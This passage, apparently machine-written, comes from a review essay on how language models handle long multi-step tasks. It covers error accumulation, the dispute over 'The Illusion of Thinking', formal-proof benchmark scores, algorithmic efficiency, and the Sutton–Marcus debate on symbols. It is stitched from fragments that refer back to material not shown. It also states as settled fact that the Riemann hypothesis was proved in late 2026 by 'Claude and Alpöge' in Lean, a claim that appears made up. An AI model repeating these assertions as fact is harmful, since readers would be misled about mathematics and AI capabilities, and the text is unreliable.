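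On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced an answer, and 21 of these (62%) were right. Another 71 runs gave no answer, and counting those as failures would reduce the rate to 20%. Some of the 71 were abandoned development runs, so the true rate is probably between the two. If errors were independent, success rates of 62% and 20% would correspond to about 99.8% and 99.2% accuracy per step.

Seven long runs included the same mistake, skipping from round 39 of the procedure to round 48, so the errors were not all independent. When Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from its input, the success rate collapsed, even though the model, prompt and message were the same.

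*LEAD* (2026) reports that models of different sizes quickly lose accuracy over long runs of easy steps. Splitting the task into small, separate pieces improved reliability more than just shortening the text the models had to read.

How much a better model helps depends on how fast the number of steps grows with problem size. If errors are independent, a model that makes one tenth as many errors per step can complete about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. It can then add numbers about ten times as long, but multiply numbers only about 3.2 times as long, because school multiplication takes about n² steps for n digits. If each unit increase in problem size doubles the number of steps, the model can handle problems only three or four units larger.

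### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument that reasoning models fail once problems get large enough comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles whose size they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

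The models did well on small puzzles, but above a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that size, they also began to write shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The Apple team took these results as evidence of a basic limit on the models' ability to reason.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He objected that the models had to write out every move. The Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens at ten tokens per move, far more than the models' limit of 64,000. He also objected to the scoring of River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. With a boat for three, no solution exists for six or more pairs, yet the Apple team had counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also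 found that models could write a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi.

These objections explain only part of the results. Solving ten disks takes roughly 10,000 tokens, well within the limit, but the models were failing at about that size. They also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Writing a program shows that a model knows the algorithm, but the Apple test measured whether it could carry the algorithm out.

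Later in 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran two of the puzzles for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when given only solvable versions, so the earlier collapse on that puzzle came largely from impossible cases. In the Tower of Hanoi, models still failed at around eight disks, even when they could write the solution a few moves at a time, so that collapse mostly reflected a real limit of those models.

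A real collapse in accuracy doesn't have to be a collapse in reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors in a model's attention add up over a long task and that the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. From this they derive a formula with two adjustable numbers, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of ways to go wrong. For q = 2, the accuracy on a task of length c simplifies to

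1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

The table shows this formula for r = 0.0001, next to a model with independent errors that has the same accuracy at length 100:

| Length of the task | Accumulating errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 91% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

Because errors accumulate, scores are nearly perfect on short tasks and then fall steeply as tasks get longer, even though r never changes. The fall looks like a sudden loss of ability, but it can happen without any change in how the model works. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts and three models from 2025. It usually fitted well and did better than a formula that assumes independent errors, but it deviated in some cases and failed completely in one.

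If errors build up over a long text, starting afresh at each step should prevent the collapse. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues showed this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake by asking a small language model for each move separately and choosing between its answers by vote. But the researchers, not the model, designed the division into steps.

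Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the four original puzzles with late-2026 models. The closest evidence comes from Blocksworld, which resembles one of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of Corrêa and colleagues' 45 Blocksworld tasks with one attempt at each, five more than the best planner. That result and GPT-5's 1,729-step plan are hard to reconcile with a general barrier to long solutions.

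### Scores on formal-proof benchmarks

PutnamBench consists of problems from the Putnam university competition, written for proof assistants. When it came out in 2024, neural provers and classical hammers solved only a handful. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 49 of 658 problems in April 2025, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover proved more than half that July. The agent Aleph has now proved 99.4% of the problems. These systems used very different amounts of computation per problem, so better models explain only part of the rise. Published solutions to old Putnam problems may also have helped, although a model still has to turn them into proofs that the checker accepts.

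Classical provers have improved far more slowly than language models, even measured by the large gap between Vampire and the 2009 version of Prover9. The problems are different, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but no improvement to saturation has produced gains on Putnam problems like those language models made in about two years.

The best agents already solve nearly every problem in PutnamBench and miniF2F, so these benchmarks can no longer show much further progress. Harder benchmarks have more room: in April 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed Aristotle first of six models on MathArena's ArXivLean, with 17%. The Riemann hypothesis was proved seven months later, so the best current systems would probably score much higher.

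Scores can change quickly on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems that require answers but not formal proofs. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier in early 2026. GPT-5.5 later reached about 75%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 13 points higher.

### How much came from better algorithms

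Much of this progress came from better algorithms rather than from training larger models with more computation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of training computation have typically been too high. An outside estimate by Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers could reach the same capability two years later with one thirty-sixth of the training computation.

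This fits the planning results, where GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to training for problems that require reasoning. This also weakens forecasts based only on model size. Bie and colleagues suggested that scaling alone was unlikely to fix long addition. They may have been right about scaling, but by autumn 2026 the problem had nearly disappeared at the lengths they tested.

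Kaplan's claim is about capabilities in general, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement in exact calculation came from algorithms. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test new algorithms. The best results on long problems often come from models that use a lot of computation while answering.

### Sutton, Marcus and learned symbols

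Researchers have long disagreed about whether neural networks need built-in symbolic machinery. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, argued in the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that benefit from more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), he says that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

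This view predicts that systems with hand-designed components will lose to general ones as methods and computers improve. Olympiad geometry supports it, because general language models now solve problems that seemed to need AlphaGeometry's special engine. PutnamBench and the planning results also support it. The success of SAT solvers doesn't contradict Sutton's essay, because the essay names search as well as learning as a general method, and SAT solvers search through millions of assignments. HAGeo's success with hand-written rules is a better counterexample, though its faster engine accounts for part of that success.

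Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that networks need built-in operations on variables, meaning rules that apply whatever value a variable takes. In an early experiment, he trained a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. It failed on odd numbers because it had never learned to write a 1 at the end. On this view, networks without symbols should keep failing on unfamiliar cases however large they become. This was a common opinion in 2025. According to Scientific American, the vast majority of AI researchers surveyed by their main professional association said that neural networks alone would not be enough to reach human-level intelligence.

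Many of the older results fit Marcus's prediction well. The network that integrated 26x⁴² but not 88x⁴² had not learned a rule with a variable in it, and neither had Llama 3.3 if renaming variables could ruin its answers. The best recent models fit the prediction less well. Changing names should not affect a system that works purely with variables, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is nearly unaffected on planning tasks. Errors on 1,000-digit sums suggest that the rule for addition is still not fully reliable in these models, but they clearly have something much closer to a rule than earlier models did.

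Marcus could reasonably count a language model that uses Lean or Python as support for combining networks with symbols. Sutton could equally point out that the model is general and learned to use these tools through training. A proof produced by such a model therefore wouldn't decide between them. A clearer test would be whether networks with built-in symbolic operations beat general models that can call the same operations as tools, given equal computation.

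*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, an essay from August 2026, takes a position between these two. It argues that people are not naturally good at formal logic and have to work to learn it. They write symbols on paper to make each step easy, and with practice they can do some steps in their heads. The essay argues that language models similarly learn to use symbol systems as external tools and absorb approximate versions of them, while intuition about promising directions drives the mathematics. If so, models should get better at exact work with training but still make mistakes without tools, and the arithmetic results match both predictions.

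The essay's evidence from the International Mathematical Olympiad is weaker. Google DeepMind's 2024 system worked in Lean and reached silver-medal standard, while its 2025 system worked in ordinary language and reached gold. But the underlying models also improved in that year, and Aristotle reached gold under Lean's strict formal rules. Claude and Alpöge also proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean.
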